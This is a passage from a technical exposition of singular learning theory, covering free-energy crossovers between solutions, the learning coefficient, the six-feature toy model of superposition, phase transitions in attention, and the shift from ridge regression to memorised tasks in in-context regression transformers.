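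The crossover point depends only on the ratio of the two gaps, and their absolute sizes determine how sharp the crossover is. With Δℓ = 0.002 and Δλ = 2, the crossover is still at 9,118 examples, but the same swing in the odds happens as the sample grows from about 6,500 to 11,700 examples.

Halving the loss gap to 0.01 moves the crossover to about 19,800, 2.17 times the previous sample size. The factor is more than two because the penalty keeps growing slowly while the smaller gain in fit accumulates. Doubling the complexity gap instead would move the crossover by the same amount.

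The simple solution's lead is largest at n = Δλ/Δℓ = 1,000. Up to that point, each new example adds more to the complex solution's extra penalty than to its gain in fit. A Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on a new example is about λ/n, so the complex solution predicts new examples better on average once Δℓ exceeds Δλ/n, which happens after n = 1,000. The simple solution still holds most of the posterior for another 8,000 examples.

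*Phase Transition in Machine Learning*, a short introduction to the subject, notes that the posterior minimises free energy, not generalisation error, and that this is not a paradox. Free energy is the running total of the losses on all the examples so far, each predicted from the ones before it. By n = 1,000 the complex solution is 118 nats behind, and it recovers less than 0.02 nats with each further example. The same delay occurs with the coin of unknown bias. The unknown-bias model starts to predict better than the fair-coin model after about 25 tosses, but its marginal likelihood takes about 80 more tosses to catch up.

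### When there is no crossover, or none within reach

If the more accurate solution also has the lower λ, both terms favour it and the log-odds are positive at every n above 1. With Δℓ = 0.02 and Δλ = −20, it leads by 158 nats at a thousand examples. Carroll and colleagues expect a network in this position to go directly to the better solution, without passing through the other one. (If the losses are equal, λ decides to leading order, a case that matters for grokking.)

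When the loss gap is very small, the crossover may require more examples than any available dataset contains. With Δλ = 20 and Δℓ = 0.0001, it occurs at about 3 million examples. With 1 million examples, the simple solution still leads by 176 nats, even though the complex one has lower loss.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this case could undermine attempts to control a model's behaviour through its training data. Suppose the behaviour its developers want is the unique lowest-loss solution, and a simpler shortcut gives nearly the same answers on the training distribution. The data then specifies the right behaviour perfectly, but at sample sizes below the crossover most of the posterior still lies on the shortcut. The argument applies to trained networks only if SGD has a similar bias toward simpler solutions, which the paper states as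 a hypothesis.

*Programs as Singularities* applies the free energy formula to Bayesian inference over slightly noisy computer programs. It finds that, at small to moderate n, a program that gives wrong answers on some inputs can have more posterior mass than a correct one if it fits well on average and has a low λ.

With more than two solutions, some may not lead at any sample size. The worked example could include a third solution with λ halfway between the other two. If its loss were 0.015 below the simple solution's, it would overtake the simple solution at about 5,800 examples, and the complex solution would overtake it at about 19,800. If its loss were only 0.005 below, it would need about 19,800 examples to overtake the simple solution. The complex solution has already taken the lead by 9,118, so the posterior would never concentrate on the third solution.

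Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on a graph of loss against λ. If the constants are equal, a sequence of Bayesian transitions must follow a curve that becomes less steep as it descends, so each step reduces loss by less per unit of added complexity than the step before.

### Constants that move the crossover

The derivation so far has assumed that the lower-order terms cancel. Written out, they are

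(m_V − m_U) log log n + (c_U − c_V)

where m is the multiplicity of each solution and c collects everything that stays bounded as n grows. The first part is usually small. At the crossover of the example log log n is 2.2, so a difference of one in multiplicity moves the crossover by about 120 examples.

The constant terms can matter much more. Chen and colleagues say they are poorly understood and assume that the prior contributes the most. A standard normal prior gives less density to solutions with larger weights, which adds half the sum of squared weights to the free energy. For one pair of solutions in the small network they studied, this correction moved the predicted crossover from 327 to 380 examples.

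A correction of that size is harmless, but the constants need not stay small in a large network. In a network with a million weights, a difference of 0.0003 in the average squared weight changes the log-odds by 150 nats under the same prior. In the worked example, the simple solution leads by at most 118 nats, so a constant larger than that in favour of the complex solution would remove the crossover and put the complex solution ahead at every sample size.

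The constant term also depends on the steepness of the loss surface, which λ does not measure. Suppose both solutions have many quadratic directions, and the curvature in a thousand of them is twice as large around the complex solution. This lowers its log posterior by 347 nats and raises the crossover sample size from 9,118 to about 27,600. The complex solution is still favored once the sample is large enough, but a prediction based on Δℓ and Δλ alone would underestimate the crossover by a factor of three.

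### Chance differences between datasets

The loss gap in the log-odds is measured on the n observed examples, so it varies from one dataset to another. We can roughly estimate this variation from the coin example, where the loss gap was also 0.02 and the difference in log probability between θ = 0.6 and a fair coin has a standard deviation of about 0.2 per toss. If the difference between the network's two solutions varies by a similar amount per example, the log-odds at n = 9,118 have a standard deviation of 0.2 × √9,118, or about 19 nats. This shifts the crossover by about 1,100 examples, so it might occur near 8,000 in one dataset and near 10,000 in another. Averaging results over many datasets therefore makes the transition look more gradual than it is in any one of them.

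Chance matters more when two solutions have equal expected loss but make different predictions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives an example in which the target function rises, stays flat and then falls, while the model can represent only a single S-shaped curve. The curve can follow the rise or the fall, and the two fits are equally good on average. On any particular sample, one fits slightly better by chance, and the posterior shifts towards it.

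They prove that this luck lowers the expected free energy by a term proportional to √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. In simulations with 100 to 600 examples, the measured free energy differed from their formula by a roughly constant amount.

If two solutions have equal loss and make the same predictions, the one with lower λ has the advantage at large n. But if their predictions differ as much as in the coin example, randomness in the data can outweigh the difference in λ. At 100 million examples, the random part of the log-odds has a standard deviation of 2,000 nats, while a λ difference of 20 contributes only 368.

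### A large-sample formula at finite n

A more basic difficulty, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the free energy formula describes the limit of large n, while finding a crossover means comparing solutions at one finite n. They write that theory alone may not be able to show whether the formula is accurate in a given range of n, and they test it by sampling from the posterior of a small network.

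A single weight w with loss 0.001w² + w⁴ shows what can go wrong. When w is very close to zero, the quadratic term dominates, so λ = ½. But for excess losses well above one millionth, the quartic term dominates, and the volume of good weights shrinks as it would for λ = ¼. The posterior concentrates on weights with excess loss up to roughly 1/n, so until n approaches a million, this weight adds to the penalty at about half the rate its true λ implies. If the complex solution had eighty such weights and the simple one had none, they would cancel the complexity gap of 20 at the sample sizes in the worked example.

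For these reasons, a predicted crossover is more trustworthy at a large sample size than at a small one. Chen and colleagues found that for some pairs of solutions with crossovers at low n, small changes in λ or the constants determined whether there was a crossover at all, and they left those cases open. Carroll and colleagues also name the lower-order terms as a gap in their own argument, especially at low n. According to *Programs as Singularities*, these terms probably play a significant role when the candidates are programs, so λ is only a starting point.

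### Where to draw the regions

Watanabe's way of dividing the prior works for any set of regions that covers the weight space, so the posterior shares always add up correctly. For the free energy formula, Chen and colleagues also require each region's lowest loss to be in its interior. If the loss is still falling at the edge, the lowest point lies on the edge, and moving the edge changes the region's free energy. In the worked example, redrawing the edge so that the simple region's lowest loss falls by 0.001 would change the log-odds at the crossover by 9 nats and delay the crossover by roughly 500 examples. This is a concern for plateaus in training, where the network may be near a saddle point.

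Chen and colleagues could check their regions because they already knew many of their network's solutions. They drew the boundaries from visible features of the weights, then sampled from the posterior to see whether most samples in a region lay close to its known solution. Transformers have no such list of known solutions, so Carroll and colleagues identify solutions by their predictions. They caution that the weights a network ends up with may not be the ones that shaped its path through training. Predictions alone can't fully identify a region, since *Programs as Singularities* shows that two algorithms that compute the same function can have different local geometry.

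## Transitions in the posterior and in training: two small networks

In 2023, Chen and colleagues published the first direct test of these predictions on a neural network. The network was small enough that they could calculate the loss and λ of its main solutions. They sampled its posterior at many dataset sizes, then trained it with SGD to see whether training passed through the same solutions. In 2026, a Bayesian theory of another small network, a single attention layer that learns to copy, allowed a similar comparison.

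### Six features in two dimensions

An autoencoder is a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower middle layer. This one takes six numbers, called features, and squeezes them into two dimensions. It is known as the toy model of superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W has two rows and six columns and b holds six biases, which makes 18 adjustable numbers. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that belongs to one feature. In every example a single feature is active, with a value μ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. When feature i is active, output j is

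ReLU(μ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) + bⱼ)

Output i should be μ and the others should be zero. If two arrows are at least 90 degrees apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and the ReLU removes any interference. At most four arrows in a plane can all be that far apart. So a square of four arrows of length 1, with zero biases, reproduces four features perfectly and ignores the other two. Each ignored feature adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss, because it is active in a sixth of the examples and its mean square when active is a third.

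With five arrows, neighbours are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also adds to the outputs on either side. Negative biases suppress this interference but also reduce the feature's own output, which longer arrows compensate for. In the best pentagon, the arrows have length 1.17 and the biases are −0.28, so a feature affects its neighbours' outputs only when its value exceeds about 0.67. A hexagon represents all six features but distorts them more. Its biases of −0.62 set a feature's own output to zero whenever the feature is below about 0.35.

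The shapes are regular because the features are interchangeable in the data. Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, and catalogued 18 families of them for six features: the hexagon, two kinds of pentagon and 15 kinds of square. The squares differ in how many of their four outputs a large negative bias has switched off, and in whether the unused outputs always give 0 or always give 1/12, the average value of a feature.

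### The pentagon and the hexagon

At the hexagon, the loss rises quadratically in 17 of the 18 directions. The exception is rotating all six arrows together, which changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them. Each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, so λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions because its sixth arrow (two numbers) and sixth bias can vary without affecting the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That leaves 14 quadratic directions and λ = 7. Adding the sixth feature to the polygon therefore constrains three more parameters and raises λ by 3/2.

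| Solution | Directions with constant loss | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output silent | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, sixth output always 1/12 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The loss gap between the silent pentagon and the hexagon is 0.02055 and the complexity gap is 1.5. With only these two terms in the log-odds, the crossover comes at n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues predict 601, because they add the correction for a standard normal prior, half the sum of the squared weights. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its correction is 6.38, compared with 3.62 for the pentagon. This difference of 2.75 nats delays the crossover by about 150 examples.

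Both gaps are small, so the formula predicts a gradual change. The hexagon's share of the two solutions' combined probability should rise from 10% at about 480 examples to 90% at about 720.

### What posterior sampling found

To test this, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves through weight space and visits each region in proportion to its probability. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each. They classified every sampled network by the number of corners in the shape its arrows form and the number of positive biases.

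The hexagon overtook the pentagon in posterior probability between 600 and 700 examples. Variants with five and four features also behaved as predicted. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as the number of examples grew. With four, the square has zero loss and had the highest posterior probability at every sample size.

The sampling is less reliable for very small and very large datasets. Below 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples resemble none of the known polygons. At 4,000 examples, most chains started in the region of the second kind of pentagon and rarely left it, although the hexagon has lower loss and the same λ. Between these sizes, the crossover point varies by chance. The difference between the two polygons' squared errors has a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 per example, enough to move the crossover by some 240 examples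 from one dataset to the next. Averaging over ten datasets reduces this variation to about 75 examples, so an observed change at 650 is compatible with a prediction of 601.

A factor of two in the published formulas makes the agreement less certain. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the loss in nats should be half the squared error, but their table gives the full squared error. Halving the losses in the table reduces the loss gap to 0.0103 and changes both predictions.

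| Terms in the log-odds | Crossover with the printed losses | Crossover with the half restored |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss, λ and prior | 601 | 1,317 |

Their description of the sampling refers to the likelihood with the factor of one half. If the sampler used it, the predicted sample size is about twice the observed one. To close that gap, the constants missing from the calculation, such as the curvature around each polygon and the volume of the pentagon's free directions, would have to favour the hexagon by nearly 6 nats. If the sampler used the full squared error, the prediction still matches the observed value. In both cases the simpler solution leads first and the more complex one later, so the evidence for this order is stronger than that for the predicted sample size.

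### Opposing staircases during training

The SGD experiments kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and increased only the number of training steps. In one design, training started from a square with a little noise added and ran for 4,500 passes through the data. Chen and colleagues chose this start so that the network would meet high-loss solutions early. The appendix shows the runs that had a transition, seven out of 30 random seeds. The other design started 400 runs from random samples of the posterior at n = 100, where high-loss solutions are still common, and trained each for 5,000 passes.

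In both designs, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of the catalogued polygons. A typical run went through three plateaus.

| Plateau | Features reproduced | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one output switched off | 3 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| Square | 4 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7.7 |

The estimates in the table come from separate, carefully tuned sampling at the exact polygons. Chen and colleagues also estimated λ along each run. Every drop in the loss came with a jump in λ̂, a pattern they named **opposing staircases**.

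The heights of the λ̂ steps are only roughly right, though the order of the estimates was more reliable. For the three solutions with known values, the tuned estimates were 7.7 instead of 7, 9.9 instead of 8.5 and 9.0 instead of 8.5. In the training runs, which needed one setting for every plateau, λ̂ went negative at the most degenerate squares.

Neubauer and Assis later reproduced the experiments and extended them to denser data, in which several features are active at once. They trained 4,000 networks across ten levels of density. Lower loss again tended to go with higher λ̂. The best shapes changed, however, and at some densities pentagons, squares and even triangles did as well as any other shape they found.

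### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The same polygons appear in the posterior and in the SGD runs, but the transitions between them need not match. A region of low loss can hold most of the posterior and still be out of reach for a process that takes small steps. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a one-way link, the **Bayesian antecedent hypothesis**. Under this hypothesis, if training moves from solution A to solution B, there is some sample size at which B overtakes A in posterior probability. Neither solution has to hold most of the posterior at that point.

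SGD transitions lower the loss, so the hypothesis mainly requires λ to rise. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, wrote in an online discussion that at large n this requirement is the only real obstruction to a Bayesian transition. The hypothesis would be hard to prove in larger networks, but estimates of λ before and after a transition can still provide evidence.

In the autoencoder, λ̂ rose in every transition that SGD made. Chen and colleagues then plotted the free energy curves with the prior constants included and found crossings for all the observed transitions except two, where the result was inconclusive. In both inconclusive cases, a square with three of its outputs switched off regains one of them, and any crossing would come at a very small n.

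This support is weaker than the number of successes suggests. When the 18 catalogued polygons are ordered by falling loss, the estimated λ rises at 15 of the 17 steps. Almost any move to a lower-loss polygon would therefore pass the test, whatever mechanism produced it. Successive transitions must also each lower the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before, which is harder to satisfy by chance. The observed sequences meet this condition, but the margin is small in the run from square to pentagon.

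The hypothesis also leaves out timing. SGD sometimes moved from the silent pentagon to the pentagon whose sixth output is always 1/12. The free energy formula, applied to the printed losses, gives the second pentagon more of the posterior only from about 1,600 examples, yet SGD made the move on a dataset of 1,000. Conversely, the hexagon holds most of the posterior at 1,000 examples, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest that this move may be very unlikely at any given step. The hypothesis allows for this because it does not require every Bayesian transition to occur in training.

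Neubauer and Assis's runs also suggest this. On the sparsest data the hexagon is the best solution, but networks that started from a noisy square seldom found it. Many got stuck with one or more outputs that never responded. A few trial runs suggested that a step size ten times larger would produce hexagons more often. The posterior does not depend on the step size, so the Bayesian calculation cannot explain this difference.

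### Later uses of the hypothesis

Later work has mostly used the hypothesis to decide what to look for. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* explicitly models the optimiser's path as an idealised Bayesian learner that sees more and more data, derives predictions about stages of learning, and tests them on networks trained in the ordinary way. A successful prediction supports the theory and its assumptions together, including the assumption that training steps can stand in for examples.

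*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies this procedure to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Unlike labels, rewards do not define a likelihood, so the theory assumes one proportional to exp(−n × regret). Under that assumption, a version of the free energy formula holds, with λ computed from the regret.

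In the experiment, an agent learns to find a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The agent first learns to move up or left with equal probability. Later it heads for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese if it can, and finally it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. Regret drops sharply at each change while λ̂ rises, as in the autoencoder.

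Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer does not follow the pattern, because loss and λ̂ fell together in some stages of its training. If those stages are moves between distinct solutions, they have no Bayesian antecedent at large n. But estimates of λ from the middle of training are too uncertain for this to clearly refute the idea that transitions in training have Bayesian antecedents.

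### A Bayesian theory of copying heads

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attention layer learns to copy the preceding token, or word piece. Language models rely on this operation when they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. In the simplified task, each input is a sequence of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V. At each position, the network must output the token before it, except at the first position, where it must output the last token in the sequence.

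The network has one layer with a single attention head. For each position, the head divides its attention among all L positions. Lavie and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the weights and averaged over all weight settings that produce the same attention pattern. This gives a posterior over patterns, and its negative logarithm serves as the free energy.

The symmetry of the task then reduces the pattern to a mixture of two simple ones. In uniform attention, every position draws equally on the whole sequence. In copying attention, it draws only on the preceding token. For ordinary softmax attention, where the shares are positive and add up to 1, a single number s describes the mixture, from 0 for uniform attention to 1 for pure copying. The prior's penalty on a pattern is proportional to

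[log((1 + (L − 1)s) / (1 − s))]²

The fraction is the attention on the preceding token divided by the attention on any other token. With sequences of 25 tokens and s = ½, the fraction is 26 and its squared logarithm is 10.6. With uniform attention, the fraction is 1 and there is no penalty. Sharper attention needs larger weights, which are less probable under the prior.

The benefit of copying grows with P, the number of training sequences, while this penalty stays the same, so P takes the place of n. Physicists call such a quantity a control parameter, and *Lecture notes* (2026) on the theory of feature learning give the number of training samples the same role. The theory of Lavie and colleagues has no λ log n term. The full posterior contains a volume term, but it is negligible in the limit of long sequences and strong regularisation that they use. Their result supports the general idea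 that fit and prior compete, but it does not test the learning coefficient.

The theory predicts a **first-order transition** for softmax attention. The free energy has two minima, one near uniform attention and one near copying. They are equally deep at about 300 training sequences. Beyond that the copying minimum is deeper, so the most probable pattern jumps from near-uniform attention to near-copying. The most probable configuration switches between the pentagon and the hexagon in the same way.

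Linear attention, which omits the softmax, behaves differently. At first the layer contributes nothing to the output. At about 23 sequences, according to the formula, a **second-order transition** begins, in which the minimum itself starts to move and uniform attention grows continuously from zero. Around 320 sequences, the pattern begins to shift from uniform attention to copying, again without a jump.

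Lavie and colleagues compared these predictions with separate networks trained on different amounts of data. They trained some with Adam, a relative of SGD, and sampled others from the posterior with Langevin dynamics. In the softmax networks, both methods showed the jump to copying and a sudden drop in loss near P = 300. The measured boundary also moved as predicted when they changed the sequence length or vocabulary size. The linear attention results also followed the theory closely, except that the Langevin samples deviated from it for a while near the shift to copying. They are less consistent about where the earlier transition occurs, giving about 100 sequences instead of 23 when they describe the experiments.

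The agreement with Adam partly follows from the setup. Lavie and colleagues show that, in the limit they study, minimising their free energy corresponds to following the gradient with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero and acts like the Gaussian prior. Some linear-attention runs ended in a local minimum, and the reported results exclude them. All the softmax runs reached the global minimum, so this selection does not affect the main result.

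The comparison also varies the amount of data, not the time spent training, so each point shows where a network ends up on a dataset of a given size. Lavie and colleagues plot several training paths over their free energy surface for linear attention and note that the paths do not follow its slope, because training moves through the weights rather than attention patterns. They argue that the first-order jump comes without warning, which would make the appearance of copying hard to predict. That conclusion applies to a series of networks trained on increasing amounts of data, so a single run could still show gradual signs before its loss drops. The theory covers only one head and random tokens, and Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer transformer as the next case to study.

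## From a general rule to memorised tasks in regression transformers

For in-context linear regression, researchers know in advance one formula that gives the best predictions for the tasks in the training set and another that gives the best predictions for all tasks of the same kind. They can therefore compare a network with both throughout training. Carroll and colleagues used this task to test whether the posterior log-odds explain why a network first learns a general rule and later replaces it with memorised tasks.

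### The task

Each task is a hidden linear rule, given by a list w of eight numbers. An input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its answer is

y = w · x + noise

where w · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The transformer reads 16 pairs of x and y that all follow the same rule. At each x it has to predict y from the pairs before it, so it starts with no examples and has fifteen by the last prediction. The loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions. Using examples in the input this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

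Before training, the researchers draw M rules from a standard normal distribution and keep them fixed, where M is the **task diversity**. Each training sequence uses one of these rules, chosen at random, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. The network therefore never sees the same sequence twice, but it can memorise the M rules. The researchers test it on newly drawn rules to see whether it has learned a general method.

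### Ridge regression and dMMSE

The generalising predictor is **ridge regression**. It treats every draw from the normal distribution as a possible rule and estimates the current one as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their answers, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ordinary least squares with the estimate shrunk towards zero, and the shrinkage matters most when there are few examples.

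The memorising predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or **dMMSE**. It considers only the M training rules and gives each rule wᵢ a weight that depends on how well it fits the pairs so far:

weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

It then predicts with the weighted average of the M rules.

Suppose each rule is a single number, the training rules are 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. After one example, x = 1 and y = 0.8, ridge estimates the rule as 0.64 and dMMSE as 0.997. If the rule is 1, dMMSE is much closer. But if the rule is 0.3, which is not a training rule, ridge approaches 0.3 as examples accumulate, while dMMSE settles on 1.

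Both predictors are Bayesian averages over possible rules and differ only in their priors. This inference happens within a single sequence while the network's weights stay fixed. It is separate from the posterior over weights, where n is the number of training sequences.

For any finite M, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of y given the context, under the distribution that generates the data. That distribution contains only the M training rules, so this average is the dMMSE prediction. Any other predictor's loss exceeds that of dMMSE by the mean squared difference between their predictions. For ridge, this excess approaches zero only as M goes to infinity.

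The gap between ridge and dMMSE shrinks slowly as the number of rules, M, grows. With the noise variance of 0.125 that Carroll and colleagues used, the first pair gives about 3 bits of information about the rule, so two or three pairs are usually enough to identify one of 64 rules. Ridge has to estimate eight unknown numbers, which takes at least eight pairs. Doubling M adds only one bit to the information dMMSE needs. By a rough calculation, the gap in squared error per prediction is 1.6 for 32 rules, 1.3 for 128, 1.1 for 362 and still almost 0.5 for 32,768, while always predicting zero gives an error of about 8.

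### The task-diversity threshold and "forgetting"

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on different numbers of tasks, M. Up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like dMMSE. With more tasks they moved towards ridge, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

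To check whether these networks only needed more training, the researchers increased the number of sequences per task and found a **task-diversity threshold** between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training moved the networks' predictions closer to dMMSE below this threshold and closer to ridge above it. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which stayed the same when training was extended from 500,000 to 2 million steps. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat, while extra width or depth raised it for the smaller network.

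*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) tracked such networks during training. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the loss on new rules fell to ridge's level and then rose again, ending between those of ridge and dMMSE. The paper called this "forgetting" and suggested that a bias towards simplicity might explain it. Carroll and colleagues call the temporary general phase **transient ridge**.

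### Tracing networks between the two predictors

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, using Adam and batches of 1,024 sequences. The 24 networks started from the same weights and differed only in M. Its values ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one network got a new rule for every sequence (M = ∞).

They compared the training runs with a method called joint trajectory principal component analysis:

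1. Generate 512 test sequences from one rule that is in every finite training set.
2. At each of 2,203 checkpoints per run, record the network's 16 predictions on every test sequence. This gives 8,192 numbers per checkpoint.
3. Combine the checkpoints from all runs and find the directions in which these lists of numbers vary most.
4. Plot each run as a curve along the first few directions, and mark the points where ridge and each dMMSE predictor fall.

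The first direction mostly tracks progress through training. The second separates ridge from dMMSE and depends most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence. With few tasks, the curves go straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks, M, increases, they bend further towards ridge before turning back towards dMMSE. Above the threshold, they go to ridge and stay there.

| Training tasks, M | Step with the lowest loss on new rules | Predictor that the final network resembles |
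|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

The plots alone would be weak evidence. Their first two directions capture only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk produces smooth, turning curves under this kind of analysis. Carroll and colleagues interpret the turns as real because they occur when the loss on new rules reaches its minimum.

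### Three predictions from the log-odds

With ridge as the simple solution and dMMSE as the complex one, the log-odds are again n Δℓ − Δλ log n plus lower-order terms. The loss gap Δℓ shrinks as M grows. The λ of dMMSE should rise with M, because the network has to store eight more numbers for each extra rule, while ridge needs no stored rules at all. Assuming that the lower-order terms cancel and that training follows a similar trade-off, Carroll and colleagues predict three kinds of run:

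- **Low M.** The dMMSE solution has both lower loss and lower λ, so the log-odds favour it at every sample size and training goes straight to it.
- **Intermediate M.** The dMMSE solution has lower loss but higher λ. The log-odds favour ridge first and dMMSE later, with a crossover that moves later as M increases, so training approaches ridge and then leaves it.
- **High M.** The loss gap is small and the complexity gap large. The crossover then lies beyond the reach of the training run, which ends at ridge.

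These predictions match the observed paths, but the paths were already partly known from the earlier work. The new test is whether the losses and λ change with M as the explanation requires.

### The measured losses and λ̂

The loss gap between the two formulas shrank as M increased. On either side of the threshold, the trained networks had about the same loss as the formula they resembled.

Because λ depends on how a particular network implements a formula, Carroll and colleagues estimated it for ridge and dMMSE by applying the sampling estimator described earlier to fully trained networks. For ridge, they took λ̂ from the network with M = ∞, and the estimates for other high-M networks approached the same value. For dMMSE, they used the networks trained on few enough tasks to end up at dMMSE. The dMMSE estimate was lower than the ridge value when there were very few tasks. It rose with M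 and passed the ridge value at about the task diversity where transient ridge first appeared, as the explanation requires. Three smaller architectures gave qualitatively similar results.

Above M = 32, however, λ̂ stopped rising, even though a network that memorises 128 rules has four times as much to store as one that memorises 32 and so should have a higher λ. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may only partly implement dMMSE. The estimates may also be unreliable, because the sampling chains for the fully trained low-M networks, which stand in for dMMSE, had not settled.

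The plateau makes the timing hard to explain. If Δλ is about the same at M = 32 and M = 128 while the loss gap shrinks by roughly a fifth, the formula predicts that the crossover will come only about a quarter later at M = 128. In training, however, the loss on new rules reached its minimum almost five times later.

### Whether the right weights were measured

The λ̂ for ridge comes from the weights of a network trained for 150,000 steps on unlimited tasks. A network trained on 64 tasks that passes near ridge at step 9,200 may have quite different weights. On the 64-task loss surface, ridge may not be a local minimum, and if the loss falls steadily from ridge towards dMMSE, the free energy formula does not apply there.

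Carroll and colleagues also estimated λ̂ throughout training, despite the problems with applying it away from a minimum. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, λ̂ rose sharply around the step where the network turned away from ridge, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger values, the rise was weaker or absent, and the turn happened around the same time as a general fall in λ̂ across all the networks, similar to the late stages Hoogland and colleagues found in their regression transformer. The direct evidence that complexity rises within a run therefore covers only part of the range of M where transient ridge occurs.

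Matching a formula on test sequences also does not show that a network carries out the corresponding algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on least-squares problems and then changed the distribution of the target values. This change reduced the transformer's accuracy much more than that of gradient descent, a standard algorithm for such problems. "Ridge" and "dMMSE" therefore describe what the regression networks predict on familiar kinds of input.

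### Training steps are not posterior samples

Suppose each training sequence counted as one example for the posterior. At M = 128, ridge's excess squared error is about 1.3 per prediction. Dividing by twice the noise variance gives 5.2 nats, or 83 nats per sequence of 16 predictions. λ can be at most about 1.3 million, which is half the number of weights. Even with a complexity gap that large, the crossover would come at about 190,000 sequences, which training reaches in fewer than 200 steps. Adding a constant of 10 nats per weight in ridge's favour would delay it by only about 300 steps.

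The network's loss on new rules kept falling until step 14,700, after 15 million sequences. A true Bayesian learner with the same dMMSE solution available would have switched to it from ridge far earlier. The log-odds can explain the order of the two solutions here, but not the timing, unless the effective n grows much more slowly than the number of sequences. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance.

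### Why networks above the threshold stay with ridge

Because Δℓ is positive for every finite M, the theory predicts that dMMSE always replaces ridge eventually, provided the network can represent dMMSE. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of this change by the end of training. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons but do not settle on one.

One possible explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to implement dMMSE well enough to beat ridge, so it has no better solution to move to. A shortage of storage alone seems unlikely, since 362 rules contain only 2,896 numbers. Reducing the network's width from 512 to 128, which removes more than nine-tenths of its weights, lowered the threshold only slightly. Raventós and colleagues also compared their networks with a version of dMMSE that remembers each rule imprecisely. Even with the best amount of imprecision,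 this version did worse on new rules than the transformer, so imprecise memory cannot fully account for the transformer's general behaviour.

Depth could still affect the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found a far higher threshold in an eight-layer network with about 1.6 million weights, fewer than the two-layer network has. A network that behaves like dMMSE has to compare the examples with every stored rule and then combine the results, which may be difficult in two layers. However, the two experiments also differed in their noise, training schedule and way of locating the threshold.

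A related task provides better evidence for a capacity limit. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general method counts which states have followed the current one so far in the sequence. The memorising method recognises the chain and uses its stored probabilities. When K was between about 94 and 7,000, the general method appeared first and the memorising method later replaced it.

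The time it lasted grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which suggests that above 7,000 chains it would last indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper limit to how many chains the memorising circuit can encode and retrieve, and the lower limit to a race between circuits, which a later section discusses. The upper limit is an extrapolation, because the training loss was still declining slowly and the networks might have memorised more chains with longer training. The fraction of chains that networks had memorised gave a consistent estimate of the upper limit.

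Insufficient training is another possible reason. The step at which networks turned away from ridge came later as M increased, so the turn might simply not have happened yet in the runs above the threshold. But just below the threshold it came at around step 30,000, long before training ended, and quadrupling the training time did not move the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' smaller network. (The next section takes up the claim that memorisation goes on growing above the threshold, along with *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which uses the same two predictors.)

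The network may also become harder to change if its weights collapse during the general fall in λ̂, as they did in Hoogland and colleagues' network. Near the threshold, the network would turn away from ridge during this same fall.

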